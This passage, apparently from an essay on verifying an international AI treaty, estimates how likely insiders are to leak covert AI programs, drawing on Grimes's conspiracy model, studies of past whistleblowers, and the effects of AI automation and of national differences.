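| 200 | 18% | 45% | 2% | 6% |
| 50 | 5% | 14% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The number of insiders is easier to estimate than *p*. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Scher and colleagues found 199 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers define contributors differently, and the lists leave out people such as data center staff. But many contributors to a secret model might not know that building it broke an agreement.

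The chance of a disclosure also depends on the time available. With 500 knowing insiders and *p* at 0.1 percent, it would be about 12 percent during a three-month training run. A 90 percent chance within three years would require about 770 knowing insiders at the higher *p* and about 7,700 at the lower one.

We don't know *p*, and using a middle value can overstate the chance of disclosure. Suppose the two values in the table are equally likely. With 500 insiders, the three-year chance of disclosure is the average of 78 and 14 percent, which is 46 percent. Averaging the two values of *p* first gives 0.055 percent, which the formula turns into 56 percent. This is too high because the chance of disclosure rises more slowly as *p* grows, so moving from the average *p* to the high value adds less than moving to the low value takes away.

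The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because everyone in a program might hear the same false briefing about a rival, or work at the same site with no way to contact outsiders. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody has a usable channel, and that otherwise *p* is 0.1 percent. With 500 insiders, the three-year chance of disclosure would be about 39 percent instead of 78. Even with 50,000 insiders, it could not exceed 50 percent. Treaty designers should therefore worry more about whether insiders have a usable channel than about how many insiders there are.

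### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

The one published attempt to estimate *p* from real secrets is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to know whether thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. He took three American scandals that insiders had exposed, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. He then used the number of people involved and the years to exposure to calculate the lowest *p* consistent with that assumption.

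| Scandal | People assumed to be involved | Years to exposure | Lowest *p*, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The figures follow correctly from his formula, but they depend heavily on how many people are assumed to have known of the program. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff because he wanted an estimate that favored the conspirators, although he thought far fewer knew. If 1,000 people had known, the same formula would give about 123 per million, 30 times as high.

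His usual figure of about 4 per million is far below both illustrative values of *p* in the table above, 100 and 1,000 per million. With 500 insiders, his figure gives a 0.2 percent chance of disclosure in one year and 0.6 percent in three, while the FBI figure gives 12 and 31 percent. The illustrative values fall on either side of the FBI estimate and look high next to the other two estimates.

Grimes presents about 4 per million as a lower bound, and counting too many people did lower his estimate. But he chose only secrets that came out. Nobody can list the projects that remain hidden, and if there are many, the average *p* across all secret projects could be lower than his estimate. His figure also fits poorly with his conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. At about 4 per million, a group of 1,000 would have only a 4 percent chance of exposure in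 ten years.

The paper also contained a mathematical error, which Grimes (2016) fixed five weeks later in *Correction*. The original equation was valid only if the number of conspirators stayed the same. When conspirators died or left, it made the total chance of exposure rise and then fall, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The corrected equation adds up the risk over time. The estimates of *p* did not change, because they assumed groups of constant size.

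The model still has a smaller flaw, which is that it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as a rate. This caps the chance of exposure within the first year at 63 percent, however many people know. For 500 insiders, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leaking per year, the model gives 33 percent, while the simpler formula gives 39 percent. The difference is negligible for the much lower leak probabilities that Grimes used.

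*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* reuses the corrected model and describes leaks as "memoryless", meaning an insider is as likely to talk in her first week as in her fifth year. The FBI case suggests otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed it, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal became public. Insiders may become more willing to tell outsiders after their managers ignore them, so disclosure would be less likely in a program's first months than later.

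### What thirty known whistleblowers add

Grimes's model doesn't cover why people speak out. Beri and Baker looked for motives in their 30 cases and found an apparently moral one in at least 26, or 87 percent. They couldn't tell in the other four. Motives were often mixed, with a grudge in at least a third of cases and a financial incentive in 27 percent. Whistleblowers like to appear selfless, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for this.

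This finding gives some support to the hope that an insider would act out of concern about the danger. But it covers only people who spoke up, and every case in the sample was successful. If most of the colleagues who stayed silent also thought the conduct was wrong, moral concern would not help predict who reports. The study therefore does not give an estimate of *p*.

Selection affects the figure for anonymity even more. Four whistleblowers (13 percent) sought anonymity. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had given classified US material to outsiders, and both were identified. Their cases are a poor guide to the risk of being identified, because sources who were never identified would rarely appear on the lists of notable cases that Beri and Baker used.

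Three other findings bear on the design of a treaty channel. At least 27 of the 30 understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, which suggests that dividing work into compartments can prevent reports even from willing staff. At least 23 first reported it while still employed, so a program that lets its critics leave may well lose the people most likely to inform on it. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. An engineer who knew that her own government could block an inspection would have good reason to doubt this too.

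The timing is more encouraging, since at least two thirds of the informants made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of the first reports stayed inside the organization, while at least 83 percent of the final ones went outside. In a covert program, an internal report could alert managers to the informant before she reached anyone who could help.

### Fewer insiders, and insiders in other countries

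All these calculations assume that a secret program needs hundreds of people. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. If AI agents reduced the number of people who knew about the program from 500 to 50, the three-year chance of disclosure at *p* = 0.1 percent would fall from 78 to 14 percent. It could fall further, since a government that needed only 50 people could choose the most loyal.

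Baker and colleagues expect that a program would still need leaders, people to build and maintain data centers, and people to oversee the AI, so some human witnesses would remain. They also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training from its own agents, but whoever did the work would become another witness, unless the government could give the job to an AI system that had never had the training.

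The evidence also comes mostly from American and British workplaces. At least 73 percent of Beri and Baker's cases occurred in the United States, as did all three of Grimes's. The Israeli disclosures broaden the record, but Israel has a press that can publish at least some military secrets. The closest example from a closed state is Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet germ-weapons program after he defected. His case shows that such a disclosure is possible, but a single case is little evidence of how often to expect one.

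An agreement between the United States and China would need informants in both countries. Suppose each country had a covert program known to 500 insiders, and each American insider had a 0.1 percent chance per year of disclosing it, compared with 0.01 percent for each Chinese insider. The chance of exposure within three years would be 78 percent for the American program and 14 percent for the Chinese one. Nobody has measured the real difference, but if American negotiators believed it was anywhere near this large, they would probably refuse to rely on whistleblowers unless inspectors could also monitor the chips.
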